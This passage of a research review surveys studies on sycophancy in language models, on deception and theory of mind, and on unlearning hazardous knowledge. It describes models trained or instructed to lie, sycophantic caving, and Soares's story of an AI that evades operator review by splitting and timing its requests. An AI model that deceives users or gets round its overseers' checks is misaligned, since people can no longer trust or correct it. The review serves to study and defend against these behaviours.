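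Lee argues that caving and correcting become distinct once the model has room to reason. Lee trained a probe to predict which wrong answers the model would correct, then tested whether it could predict which right answers the model would abandon. With short replies from Qwen3-4B, the probe ranked a random abandoned answer above a random kept one 59–67% of the time, depending on the layer. With full replies, the figure was 41–49%, which is no better than guessing.

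But the probe used activations from before the reply began, which were the same in both conditions. The result suggests that reasoning can override an initial tendency to change the answer. It doesn't show that caving and correcting use different machinery during the reasoning. Lee tested steering in Qwen3-4B only on answers given without reasoning, so it's unclear whether steering would leave self-correction intact in longer replies.

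Lee withdrew an early measurement that had looked like strong evidence of sharing, a cosine of 0.785 between the directions for caving and correcting. The same calculation gave values between 0.6 and 0.9 when Lee shuffled the labels at random. Aamir and Bin Adil avoided a similar mistake by testing a direction for caving on questions left out of the calculation. In a pilot with 52 examples, the direction seemed to work well, with an AUROC of 0.81, but it did little better than guessing on the left-out questions. More data raised the result on left-out questions only to 0.58.

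Steering only when the model's first answer is right would preserve its ability to correct wrong ones. Lee tried this, using a classifier to estimate whether the first answer was right. The classifier raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by at most 0.4 points, whereas a perfect one would have raised it by 6.9. As with fabrication, much of the harm to the wanted capability comes from the model's limited ability to detect its own errors.

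### Over-correction

Developers can also fine-tune a model on examples of disagreeing with users' false claims. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models trained this way still accept true claims. They took 1,000 questions that the models had answered wrongly and added the correct answer as a tentative suggestion from the user ("I think the answer is …, I am not sure"). The fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 accepted only 35.2%, 27.4% and 46.7% of these corrections, respectively.

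SMART, the researchers' own method, did better, with acceptance rates of 72.1%, 64.8% and 79.6%. It generates many lines of reasoning for each question and explores more alternatives where the model is uncertain. It rewards each step for reducing uncertainty about the right answer, and the whole line of reasoning for reaching that answer. Reinforcement learning then makes the successful lines more likely.

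The table compares four methods on Qwen2.5-7B. Without any of them, the model was right 11.5% of the time when the user's question contained an error.

| Method | Right answers when the user introduces an error | Valid corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to think step by step | 7.5% | 73.3% |
| Fine-tuning on disagreement | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers only | 37.0% | 50.2% |
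| SMART | 50.3% | 79.6% |

If the methods only made the model more or less deferential, improving the result in one column should worsen the other. SMART had the best result in both, so it must have improved the model's ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones. This is among the best evidence that training can reduce sycophancy without simply making a model stubborn.

Beigi and colleagues don't report how many valid corrections the untreated models accepted, so ordinary fine-tuning could have done more or less damage than it appears. Their test also uses a user's hesitant guess, which carries little evidence. To do well, a model has to recognize the right answer once someone mentions it, which is a different skill from judging whether a source deserves trust. The results therefore don't show how SMART would affect a model's response to a textbook.

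### Training for warmth

Helpfulness is partly a matter of tone. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested the effects of training models for a warmer tone. They rewrote 3,667 replies from real conversations to sound warmer without changing the content, then fine-tuned five models on them, including Llama-8B and GPT-4o.

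The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. After warmth training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions about common misconceptions, 5.2 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. On average, the warm models' error rates were about 7 points higher than the original models' on plain questions, 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief, and about 12 points higher when the user expressed sadness.

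Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before and kept their scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length barely changed the result. The researchers also trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the warm models' extra errors. Asking for warmth in a system prompt had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

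The updating account explains at most part of these findings. Errors rose even when the user made no claim at all, and a user's sadness is not evidence about a medical question. Two other explanations fit the findings better: approval-seeking, and imitation of people, who often soften hard truths to protect a relationship.

The evidence for this entanglement comes from side effects, since Ibrahim and colleagues didn't examine the models' internals. Warmth and error may share machinery, or the models may have learned from human writing that the two tend to occur together. If the link is only a learned association, training on warm replies that correct the user should weaken it.

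### How separable the behaviors are

Models represent different kinds of agreement differently. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared agreement with claims that a model knew to be false, agreement with true claims, and exaggerated praise. In early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to 0.07.

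The behaviors also seemed to separate under steering. Steering toward sycophantic agreement raised it by 16.6 points on average across layers, while the largest change in either of the other behaviors averaged only 1.0 point. Steering against genuine agreement lowered it and left sycophantic agreement nearly unchanged.

But before steering, the model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones, so steering toward agreement could only add sycophantic agreement, and steering away from it could only remove genuine agreement. A single direction for agreement of any kind would therefore have given much the same results. These tests also added sycophancy to a model that had little, which is easier to do cleanly than removing it.

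A harder test avoids part of this problem. On questions about common misconceptions, the unsteered model agreed with the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its answers. Steering along the direction for sycophantic agreement still changed that behavior 4.5 times as much as it changed the others. This result and the different directions in the middle layers are fair evidence that the behaviors are partly separate.

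How researchers construct a steering direction affects what it damages. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, built a direction from the difference between agreeing and disagreeing responses in Llama-3-8B, without regard to whether the agreement was justified. Buchan then presented the model with both sides of each topic. The model agreed with 96% of established facts, such as that the Earth is round. On some other topics, such as whether cats or dogs are better, it agreed with whichever side the user took, 93% of the time on average. Steering reduced this indiscriminate agreement by 89% and agreement with facts by 14%.

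Empty agreement and factual agreement occupied largely different parts of the activation space, yet the steering direction overlapped equally with both. Buchan concludes that a distinction can be readable in a model's activations without being usable for control. That is true of this direction, but one that contrasted the two kinds of agreement might work better.

Steering a few attention heads has given more encouraging results. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, steered heads in the middle layers of two small models. Accuracy after a challenge rose from 42.6% to 53.6% in Gemma-3-4B and from 37.2% to 49.3% in Llama-3.2-3B, while the accuracy of first answers changed little.

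Lee's formula lets us calculate how the self-correction rate changed. In Llama, the cave rate fell from 51.7% to 25.0%, which implies that the correction rate fell only from about 25% to 22%. In Gemma, the cave rate fell from 40.7% to 34.4%, which implies that the correction rate rose from about 24% to 39%. These models wrote free-form answers, while Lee's steered model had to choose an option immediately, so the choice of heads may not be the only reason their results differ.

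Steering vectors made without sycophancy data can also reduce sycophancy. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) used ready-made vectors that push a model toward the persona of a skeptic, a judge or a devil's advocate. On questions about philosophical opinions, these vectors had on average 68% of the effect of a purpose-built sycophancy vector in Gemma 2 27B, and 98% in Qwen 3 32B.

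To check for contrarian behavior, Kelkar and colleagues gave the steered Qwen model eight true claims and eight false ones. With the skeptic and judge vectors, the model gave the correct fact in all 16 cases. But a model that wrongly disputed 30% of true claims would still answer all eight true claims correctly about 6% of the time. Random vectors of the same strength also reduced sycophancy in Qwen, so part of the reduction in that model may come from disturbing the network in any direction.

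### Opinions, praise and emotional validation

A developer who stops a model from adopting false claims may leave other kinds of flattery in place. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares factual sycophancy, in which a model adopts a user's false claim, with opinion sycophancy, in which it abandons a neutral position to endorse the user's view. The directions for the two were closely aligned in Gemma-3-12B (cosine 0.84) but not in Llama-3.1-8B (cosine −0.11). Steering Llama with a separate vector for each kind reduced opinion sycophancy to 7% and factual sycophancy to 9%, compared with 14% and 11% for a single combined vector. A developer would have to check each model before relying on one fix for both.

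The updating account explains little about praise and emotional validation. A model that calls a weak poem brilliant, or takes the user's side in a family quarrel, may not have revised any answer. Shapira and colleagues confine their account to factual sycophancy, and their results from pruned models support that limit. After pruning, the share of overly positive feedback on users' work barely changed in Llama (49.4% to 49.9%) and rose in Qwen (42.2% to 47.9%). Average scores for validating users, avoiding direct criticism and accepting the user's framing stayed above 90% in both models. Vennemeyer and colleagues likewise found that the direction for praise was nearly perpendicular to those for both kinds of agreement, and that they could steer praise largely independently.

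Approval-seeking is the more natural explanation for these behaviors, but showing that they don't depend on the machinery of updating doesn't prove that approval-seeking causes them. Suppressing this kind of flattery could also damage a different capability, the model's ability to encourage and comfort people.

Deciding which warm replies are failures is harder than checking a factual answer. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes calling a reply sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, the model shifts toward it, and the shift makes the reply less truthful, less independent or less complete in some way that matters. On this definition, a model can tell a user that their anger is understandable without being sycophantic, but not if it also leaves out an obvious reason to think the other person was right.

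Experiments have not yet separated deserved praise from flattery inside a model. Vennemeyer and colleagues counted all exaggerated praise as sycophantic, whether or not the user deserved a compliment. Steering against the praise direction they found might therefore remove deserved encouragement along with flattery, much as fine-tuning on disagreement made models reject valid corrections.

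## Deception and theory of mind

Deception in the strict sense requires a plan to give someone a false belief. A model that calls a weak poem brilliant may have no such plan. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) explain why deception requires theory of mind. The false belief is an intermediate goal in the deceiver's plan, so the deceiver has to understand that other people can be wrong.

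Suppose a burglar asks a model which room contains an espresso machine. The machine is in the dining room, the bedroom contains only a plastic fork, and the model has instructions to keep the machine for itself. Deceiving the burglar takes four steps:

1. Represent the truth. The machine is in the dining room.
2. Represent the listener's belief. The burglar doesn't know where the machine is and will probably trust the answer.
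3. Predict the effect of a statement. If the model says "the bedroom", the burglar will look there.
4. Choose the statement for the sake of that effect.

The first step requires knowledge of the world, and the second and third require theory of mind. Only the fourth involves a disposition to deceive. An honest model could go through the first three steps and then say "the dining room", or decline to answer.

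Teaching, tact and negotiation use the first three steps as well.

| Situation | What the speaker knows | What the listener believes | What the speaker wants to achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading a burglar | The machine is in the dining room | Nothing yet | The burglar looks in the bedroom |
| Teaching fractions | 1/3 is larger than 1/4 | 1/4 is larger, because 4 is larger than 3 | The pupil sees why 1/3 is larger |
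| Receiving a bad gift | The gift is disappointing | The gift will please | The giver doesn't feel hurt |
| Selling a car | The seller would accept $8,000 | The seller wants at least $10,000 | The buyer offers close to $10,000 |

A model that couldn't represent a pupil's mistaken belief would teach badly. Tact is a harder case for developers, because the kind reply is sometimes false. For example, if someone asked whether a disappointing gift they had given was liked, a model that never created false beliefs would have to tell them the truth or change the subject.

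### Misleading people without theory of mind

Not all misleading behavior involves these steps. A model that fabricates a birthday can mislead a user without representing anyone's beliefs. Some early lies may be similar. *Peeking and lying in the temptation resistance paradigm in 2.5-year-olds* suggests that very young children lie impulsively more than deliberately, because they are only beginning to control their responses. *Deceptive behaviour in autism*, a review, describes a study in which six of 14 autistic adolescents and adults passed a deception game. Only two of the six could predict where their opponent would look. A player can win this kind of game by following a simple rule, such as pointing to the empty box.

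Lying also takes little theory of mind when the listener can't check the answer. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Along*, had models mislead an opponent who was trying to extract private information. In an early version of the task, where the opponent couldn't test the answers, two Gemini models fooled it every time and Qwen3-32B fooled it in 85.7% of conversations. Weakening a model's theory of mind would therefore mainly prevent lies that have to fit what the listener already knows, and would do little to prevent lies that the listener can't check.

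### Deep deceptiveness

If theory of mind is worth keeping, a developer might instead train a model to avoid deceptive thoughts. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, argues in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) that this may stop working as an AI becomes better at solving problems in general. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Deceiving its operators would sometimes help an AI achieve its goals. This is a fact about the AI's situation, whatever the AI happens to think about.
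2. A general problem-solver finds and uses what helps it achieve its goals, often by combining methods it learned on unrelated problems.
3. Training against deception blocks only thoughts that resemble the ones it penalized.
4. A sufficiently general AI will therefore reach the benefits of deception by a route that the training left open.

Soares illustrates this with a story about an AI that sends experiments to a biology lab. Long instructions cause delays because the operators review them. The AI's training blocks it from thinking about avoiding review, but it can notice that something causes delays. It translates the problem into an abstract graph, as it normally does for strategy games and network routing, and searches for a solution. The solution it finds is to wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen small requests first. No single step looks deceptive, but the resulting plan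 gets around the operators' checks.

Soares calls the story fanciful, but the kind of shared machinery it describes is plausible. The AI bypassed the block by reframing a problem, and an AI that couldn't reframe problems would be much less useful. Extending the block to abstract graphs could also make the AI worse at strategy games.

The first premise holds for many ordinary goals. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) put models in the role of a salesperson and found that dishonesty could help them reach the sales goal. But the premise depends on the goal, as Soares acknowledges. One possible solution is an AI for which the answer to "should I deceive the operators?" really is no. A commenter on the essay suggested that, because deception is a relation between the AI and a person, such an AI could treat a person's false belief as a bad outcome and avoid it through ordinary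 planning.

Experiments by Xiao and colleagues give some support to the second premise. Their trained models learned tactics that the prompt didn't mention, such as recovering after the opponent caught them in a lie. But the models' role called for misleading the opponent. The result shows that training can produce unforeseen ways to do a task, but it doesn't show that a model will find ways around an aversion. Another commenter argued that an AI with a real aversion to deception wouldn't spend effort looking for loopholes, so it would find one only by accident. This seems right for a modest search, but accidents become more likely as the search gets broader.

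The third premise has better evidence. Researchers at Anthropic induced open models to lie in 12 settings, then trained them to report whether they had lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies used in training, but was only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. A block that relied on such a detector would miss many unfamiliar lies. The same commenter suggested a more thorough detector, which would translate each plan back into plain terms and also count the search for loopholes as deceptive. In the biology story, it would have to identify why a particular weekday helps, presumably because a less careful operator is on duty. This check wouldn't require restricting the AI's use of graphs, but the detector would have to understand the plan about as well as the AI does.

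The most substantial reply is that honesty should be one of the AI's goals. A filter against deception leaves the AI's problem-solving ability working to get around the filter. An AI that wanted to communicate honestly would use the same ability to look for ways its plans might mislead people, and would count finding one as progress. On this view, greater intelligence makes honesty more robust.

Critics of this reply doubt that training can produce such a goal. To an AI, being penalized for deception looks much like being penalized for getting caught. An AI committed to its own idea of honesty or helpfulness might also refuse correction when that idea is slightly wrong. And an AI may need to understand itself and people well before it can hold such a goal stably, by which point a failed attempt is already dangerous. The reply's defender conceded these failures were possible but thought developers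 could contain a less capable AI while its goals were still forming.

Soares's argument is a good reason not to rely on a filter alone. It doesn't show that honesty conflicts with general problem-solving, because the conflict depends on goals that reward deception. It also leaves open how strongly the ability to understand other minds leads to deception in practice, which experiments can test.

### Teaching theory of mind to children

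The first direct test, Ding and colleagues' *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015), studied three-year-olds who had not yet started to lie. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*, each child hid a candy under one of two cups, and a researcher asked where it was and then looked wherever the child pointed. The child could win the candy only by pointing to the empty cup. The study continued with the 42 children who told the truth in all ten rounds.

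Random assignment should make the two groups equally honest at the start, so a later difference must come from the training or from chance. One group had six sessions on theory of mind. In one exercise, the children found that a pencil box held something other than pencils, and had to say what a person who hadn't looked inside would expect. The control group learned about physical concepts. Afterward, the children with theory-of-mind training were significantly more likely than the control group to lie in the game, and the difference lasted for more than a month.

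In a similar experiment with older children, Gao, Chen and colleagues studied polite lies (*Advanced theory of mind and children’s prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, 2024). They gave nine- and ten-year-olds a disappointing gift, such as a garbage bag, and selected 66 who didn't pretend to like it. About half then spent four lessons discussing what characters in stories believed and intended. Two weeks later, these children scored 0.81 on a two-point scale of polite lying, compared with 0.21 for the control group. After six months, they no longer outscored the control group on polite lying or theory of mind.

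Theory of mind and polite lying were positively correlated, as one would expect if polite lying depends on theory of mind. But some of the stories were about people who lie to get what they want. In one, a girl who wants a turn on a swing falsely tells the friend using it that the friend's mother said to go home. The lessons may have taught lying as a tactic as well as improving theory of mind. Improvement in theory of mind also explained only 6.4% of the variation in polite lying.

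Studies that follow children without training them have produced conflicting results on whether understanding false beliefs predicts later lying. Wang, Gao and Shao (2024), in *Earlier false belief understanding predicts later lie-telling behavior in preschool children*, tested 104 children three times, four months apart. Children who understood false beliefs better at one test lied more at the next, while earlier lying did not predict later understanding. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, gave 97 children similar tests at similar intervals and found that understanding false beliefs did not predict lying. Simpler abilities, such as knowing that people can want different things, did predict it, as did the ability to suppress an automatic response. Wang and colleagues report that two reviews of the wider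 literature found real but small associations.

The causal link in children is therefore probably real but not very strong. The game also gave every child a reason to lie, since lying could win them candy they already wanted, so the training could have made them better at deceiving without making them more willing to do it. Even the control group lied more often as Ding and colleagues repeated the game over six days, which suggests that practice at a rewarded game can partly substitute for lessons about other minds.

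### Training a double agent

Xiao and colleagues ran a comparable experiment on language models. One model, the defender, has to protect information about an employee called Diana. Another, the attacker, tries to find out her department and team. Both have information about the company's structure, and the attacker may also have some about Diana, such as that she works in Operations. The defender isn't told what information the attacker has. In that example, if the defender names a department outside Operations, the attacker will detect the lie. The defender's best strategy is to find out what the attacker believes and then give a false answer consistent with those beliefs.

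The researchers trained Qwen3-14B with two possible rewards. The fooling reward went to defenders whose attacker left satisfied with a wrong answer and learned nothing new that was true. The theory-of-mind reward went to defenders that correctly estimated what the attacker knew at the start. Some prompts included strategy notes. The table shows how often each defender fooled the attacker and how often it estimated the attacker's knowledge correctly.

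| Reward in training | Fooling, with notes | Theory of mind, with notes | Fooling, no notes | Theory of mind, no notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 36.0% | 36.0% | 28.0% | 26.0% |
| Theory of mind only | 43.6% | 53.3% | 34.7% | 29.3% |
| Fooling only | 46.7% | 49.0% | 42.7% | 39.3% |
| Both | 51.3% | 58.7% | Not reported | Not reported |

Each reward improved both skills, with or without the notes. The effect was larger when the attacker already knew something. In those conversations, with notes, rewarding theory of mind alone raised the fooling rate from 13.2% to 40.6%, compared with 34.4% for the fooling reward.

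The results without notes are fair evidence that learning to fool people improves theory of mind, but little evidence that learning theory of mind improves deception. The percentages match a test of 150 conversations. If that was the size of the test, the theory-of-mind reward produced only ten more successful deceptions and five more correct estimates, and chance could easily explain differences that small. The fooling reward produced 20 more correct estimates, which is harder to attribute to chance.

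Two other results fill part of that gap. The fooling rate of Ministral-3-14B, a model from a different company, rose from 36.7% to 72.7% when the researchers rewarded its theory of mind. But they also rewarded it for short and correctly formatted replies, which may account for some of the gain. More convincingly, when they gave an untrained Qwen defender a description of what the attacker already knew and changed nothing else, its fooling rate rose from 37.3% to 68.0%. With the same kind of description, Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose from 58.7% to 99.3%.

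Accurate knowledge of the attacker's beliefs makes deception more successful in this task. But the defenders' role already called for misleading the attacker, just as the hide-and-seek game gave children a reason to lie. The experiment measures how well a model deceives when told to, and provides little evidence about whether better theory of mind makes a model more likely to deceive a user who asks an ordinary question.

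### Knowing the truth and deciding to lie

Studies of model internals mostly suggest that a model that lies still keeps track of the truth, rather than having lost track of it. Pandey found that some attention heads involved in sycophancy also distinguish true statements from false ones, and extended the comparison to models instructed to lie. In seven models, between 25% and 74% of the most important heads for sycophancy were also among the most important for instructed lying.

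In Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4, Pandey also traced how these heads influenced one another and the output. Among the connections common to sycophancy, judging false statements and instructed lying, effects correlated at 0.97 or higher between tasks. The three tasks used differently worded prompts, so a shared template can't explain the correlation. The models seem to use much of the same machinery to detect that a statement is false, whatever they then output.

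The machinery that tracks users' false beliefs also supports honesty. When Pandey removed the direction that distinguishes users' wrong beliefs from their right ones, sycophantic agreement rose from 10.5% to 100% in Gemma-2-27B and by 27 percentage points in Llama-3.3-70B. A model has to detect an error before it can correct it, so a developer who found this direction active during lies and removed it would make the model less honest.

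Huan and colleagues looked for parts that a model needs for lying but not for telling the truth. They asked Llama-3.1-8B factual questions and told it to answer falsely. The middle layers were already producing candidate lies, such as Sydney for the capital of Australia, at the few formatting tokens that mark the end of the question and the start of the reply.

The researchers worked out a rough sequence by blocking connections one group at a time. Information about the subject of the question reaches the formatting tokens around layer 10, and the instruction to lie reaches them around layers 11 and 12. The result reaches the last token before the reply around layer 13. Switching off the MLPs at the formatting tokens in the first half of the network often made the model tell the truth. The researchers did not find this pattern when they applied the same interventions to truthful answers.

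The researchers then searched for the attention heads whose removal reduced lying the most. Switching off 12 of the model's 1,024 heads reduced false answers to about the rate of ordinary mistakes. With 20 heads switched off, a model that had described Jeff Bezos as a cook from New Orleans correctly described him as the founder of Amazon, although the prompt still asked for a made-up answer. The model still had the facts and could state them fluently.

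This separates telling a lie on request from knowing the truth, but it shows little about theory of mind. A model can give a false capital for Australia without considering what anyone believes. The 12 heads might also only carry the instruction to answer falsely, in which case switching them off could stop the model from writing fiction or playing a character who lies. Huan and colleagues report that their interventions preserved performance on standard benchmarks, which test either skill only weakly.

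They also found that white lies, malicious lies, lies of omission and outright false statements had distinguishable directions in the model's activations. If those directions are separate enough, a developer could reduce malicious lies without making the model less tactful.

### Making "self" and "other" more alike

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tested a method that looks especially risky for theory of mind. The idea is that a model has no reason to mislead itself, so if it processes advice to a person the same way as advice to itself, it should give honest advice to both.

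The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in who received the advice. In one, the model plans to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob has the same plan, and the model has to suggest a room to him. Fine-tuning then reduced the average squared difference between the two prompts' activations at one attention layer. The training did not directly penalize deceptive answers.

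The main test resembled the espresso machine example. The table gives the results before and after training. MT-Bench is a test of general conversational ability, scored out of 10.

| Model | Deceptive answers | MT-Bench | Says where Bob thinks the object is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6% → 17.3% | 7.26 → 7.3 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% → 9.4% | 8.81 → 8.4 | 100% → 100% |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100% → 2.7% | 8.96 → 8.5 | 100% → 95.2% |

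Asking the models to be honest had almost no effect. The training generalized to new scenarios, at least in the larger models. In a treasure hunt with different wording, deceptive answers fell from nearly 100% to zero in Gemma and CalmeRys, but stayed at 99.7% in Mistral.

The last column is a direct but easy test of theory of mind after training against deception. The model finds an object in one room, and Bob finds an identical object in another room and mentions it. The model then has to say where Bob thinks the object is. Bob's belief is true, and a model could answer correctly by repeating the room that appears next to his name in the prompt. All three models had perfect scores before training, so the test could only detect a decline large enough to affect answers to a question this easy.

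Another, simpler reason for the fall in deception could be that the training taught the models to name the room with the expensive object, which was always the honest answer in the main test. The two explanations that Carauleanu and colleagues print from the trained Mistral model don't remove this doubt. In both, the model points Bob to the right room but describes the cheap object in the other room as a decoy, which nothing in the prompt supports. An easy check would be to have Bob ask for the cheap object, a plastic fork, in which case an honest model should send him to the bedroom.

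A proper test of theory of mind would give Bob a false belief. Bob might see the espresso machine in the bedroom and leave, and then someone moves it to the dining room. The model should predict that Bob will look in the bedroom, but should still tell him the truth if he asks where it is. A model that had merged its own view with Bob's would wrongly predict that he will look in the dining room, though it would still answer him correctly.

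The questions would also need to vary. Keller and Eisenmann describe tests in which GPT-3.5, an early chat model, correctly predicted that someone would misjudge the contents of a mislabeled bag, but made the same prediction when the bag was transparent. In later work, stating that the person could see through the bag fixed many errors of this kind. A model could therefore fail because it missed a physical detail, or pass because it had seen the standard puzzle in training.

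### Ability, incentive and disposition

The experiments on children and on double agents concern the ability to deceive, while a developer mostly wants to change the disposition. How much a better theory of mind matters depends on how often the model tries to deceive:

successful deceptions = share of conversations with an attempt × success rate per attempt

Suppose a model attempts deception in 1% of the conversations in which the other party already knows something. It would succeed in about 0.13% of these conversations at the untrained Qwen defender's success rate of 13.2%, and in about 0.41% at the 40.6% rate the defender reached with the theory-of-mind reward. If the model never attempted deception, better theory of mind would not change how often it deceived anyone.

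The formula treats the two factors as independent, but training can link them. Suppose a developer rewards a model for sales, and some sales depend on lies. Each successful lie then earns a reward, so a model whose lies succeed three times as often gets three times as much reward for lying. Better theory of mind would therefore strengthen the disposition to lie, even though nobody intended it to. Soares's first premise applies here through the reward. The remedy is to stop rewarding sales that depend on lies. Weakening the model's understanding of customers would also reduce the reward for lying, but it would make the model worse at explaining the product.

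There is fairly good evidence that developers can separate a model's disposition to lie from its knowledge of the truth. The evidence that they can separate that disposition from theory of mind is much weaker, because it rests largely on the question about where Bob thinks an object is. Nothing in these studies suggests that an honest model must understand people less well. The ability to deceive is harder to separate from theory of mind, because a model that can work out what a pupil wrongly believes, and what would change the pupil's mind, already has most of what it needs to mislead.

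## Unlearning and the damage to nearby knowledge

Researchers studying fabrication, flattery and deception have mostly had to work with the overlaps already present in a model. In unlearning, which removes knowledge from a model, researchers can also vary the overlap and measure how the damage to other knowledge changes. They start with a forget set, the data whose influence a developer wants to remove, and a retain set, the data on which performance should stay the same. Questions that seem to belong to both sets are the hard cases.

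### Why hazardous and benign knowledge overlap

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that has unlearned how to make bioweapons. A user asks it whether botulinum toxin is an appropriate treatment for migraine. The toxin is a possible weapon, but it is also a legitimate migraine drug, sold as Botox. To explain the treatment, a model has to know that the toxin blocks signals from nerve endings, that the effect lasts for months and that the dose must be tiny. The same facts explain why the toxin is so dangerous, so a model that has lost them can't help the patient.

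Computer security has the same problem. To confirm that a patch fixes a vulnerability, an engineer has to understand how an attacker would exploit it. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) gives three reasons why harmful and legitimate knowledge overlap inside a model. Defensive and offensive texts use the same vocabulary. The early and middle layers build general concepts that both kinds of text need, and processing diverges mainly in later layers. Superposition also makes unrelated features share neurons. Wider models might reduce the incidental overlap from superposition, but they would not remove the overlap in subject matter, because the pharmacology of botulinum toxin is the same in a clinic and a weapons program.

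### Two unlearning methods

Ordinary training lowers a model's prediction error, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, raises that error on the forget set instead. Since −log p has no upper limit, gradient ascent can go on pushing down tokens that the model already predicts badly, and it may wreck the model in the process. Weighted gradient ascent reduces this problem and adds a term for the retain set:

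loss = error on retain set − λ × weighted error on forget set

The weighted error multiplies each token's −log p by p^α. With α at 0.1, a token that the model predicts with 90% probability has a weight of 0.99, and one at 0.1% has a weight of 0.50. The method therefore gives somewhat more weight to what the model still knows. λ sets how much harm to the retain set is acceptable for a given amount of forgetting.

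Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced a different method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), along with a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. RMU acts on the activations at one chosen layer:

loss = ‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + β × ‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

h stands for the current activations and h₀ for the activations before unlearning. The first term pushes the activations on forget-set text toward a vector with a random direction u and a length set by c. The second term, weighted by β, keeps the activations on retain-set text close to h₀. When a text resembles the forget set, the later layers receive noise instead of the usual signal. According to *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), RMU can lower scores on the hazardous biology questions without greatly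 reducing scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

Both formulas protect only what the retain set contains. If it has nothing on medical uses of toxins, neither formula penalizes the loss of that knowledge. Even knowledge that seems to have been removed often returns after a little further training, as Bengio and colleagues note.

### Separating knowledge during training

Instead of searching a finished model for biology, a developer can decide during pretraining where the biology will go. This approach is called gradient routing. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking, which works as follows:

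1. Reserve a small part of the network for biology. In a model with 254 million parameters, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer.
2. On text labeled as biology, run the model normally and compute the gradients, which indicate how each weight should change to reduce the error. Then set the gradients outside the reserved part to zero, so that only the reserved part learns from this text.
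3. On some of the text that is clearly not biology, switch the reserved part off while the model processes it. The rest of the network learns to manage without it.
4. Train normally on everything else.
5. After training, set the reserved weights to zero.

Labels can miss some biology, such as the biology in an article about medicine. But once the reserved part has begun to specialize, unlabeled biology mostly changes that part too, an effect called absorption. Shilov and colleagues measured it by training models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove and up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabeled. In their largest model for this test, with 64 million parameters, the rest of the network learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 0.5% to 2% of the unlabeled text, a share that was higher in smaller models.

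### A controlled test of entanglement

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt used Selective Gradient Masking to create models that differed in how separate their knowledge of biology was from their other knowledge, so that they could apply the same unlearning methods to each. They trained six models with 254 million parameters each on English Wikipedia. One had ordinary training, and the other five used Selective Gradient Masking for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training. The researchers skipped the method's final step, so every model kept its knowledge of biology.

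Biology articles, 3.7% of the text, formed the forget set. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment formed an adjacent set, and everything else was the retain set. To check that the training had worked, Wybitul and colleagues compared the models' final-layer activations on texts from the three sets, using three statistical measures of separation. On all three measures, biology moved away from the other subjects as the share of masked training grew. Most of the change came between 40% and 60%, so in effect three models were entangled and three were separated.

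Wybitul and colleagues then unlearned biology with weighted gradient ascent, with RMU, and with weight divergence regularization, which trains on the retain set while pushing the weights as far as possible from their original values. None of the methods used information about how the models had been trained. They compared the damage at the same amount of forgetting, a rise of 0.4 in the prediction error on biology, which cuts the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by about a third.

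| Unlearning method | Cost to retained subjects, most entangled model vs. most separated | Cost to adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times as high | About 4 times as high |
| RMU | About 4 times as high | No clear order |
| Weight divergence regularization | About 1.3 times as high, with overlapping error ranges | Same order, with overlapping error ranges |

The fourfold difference matters less in practice under RMU, because RMU did very little damage to the retain set in any of the models, roughly a hundredth of what weight divergence regularization did. The model with 20% masked training also didn't fit the pattern under RMU, where it did about as well as the separated models.

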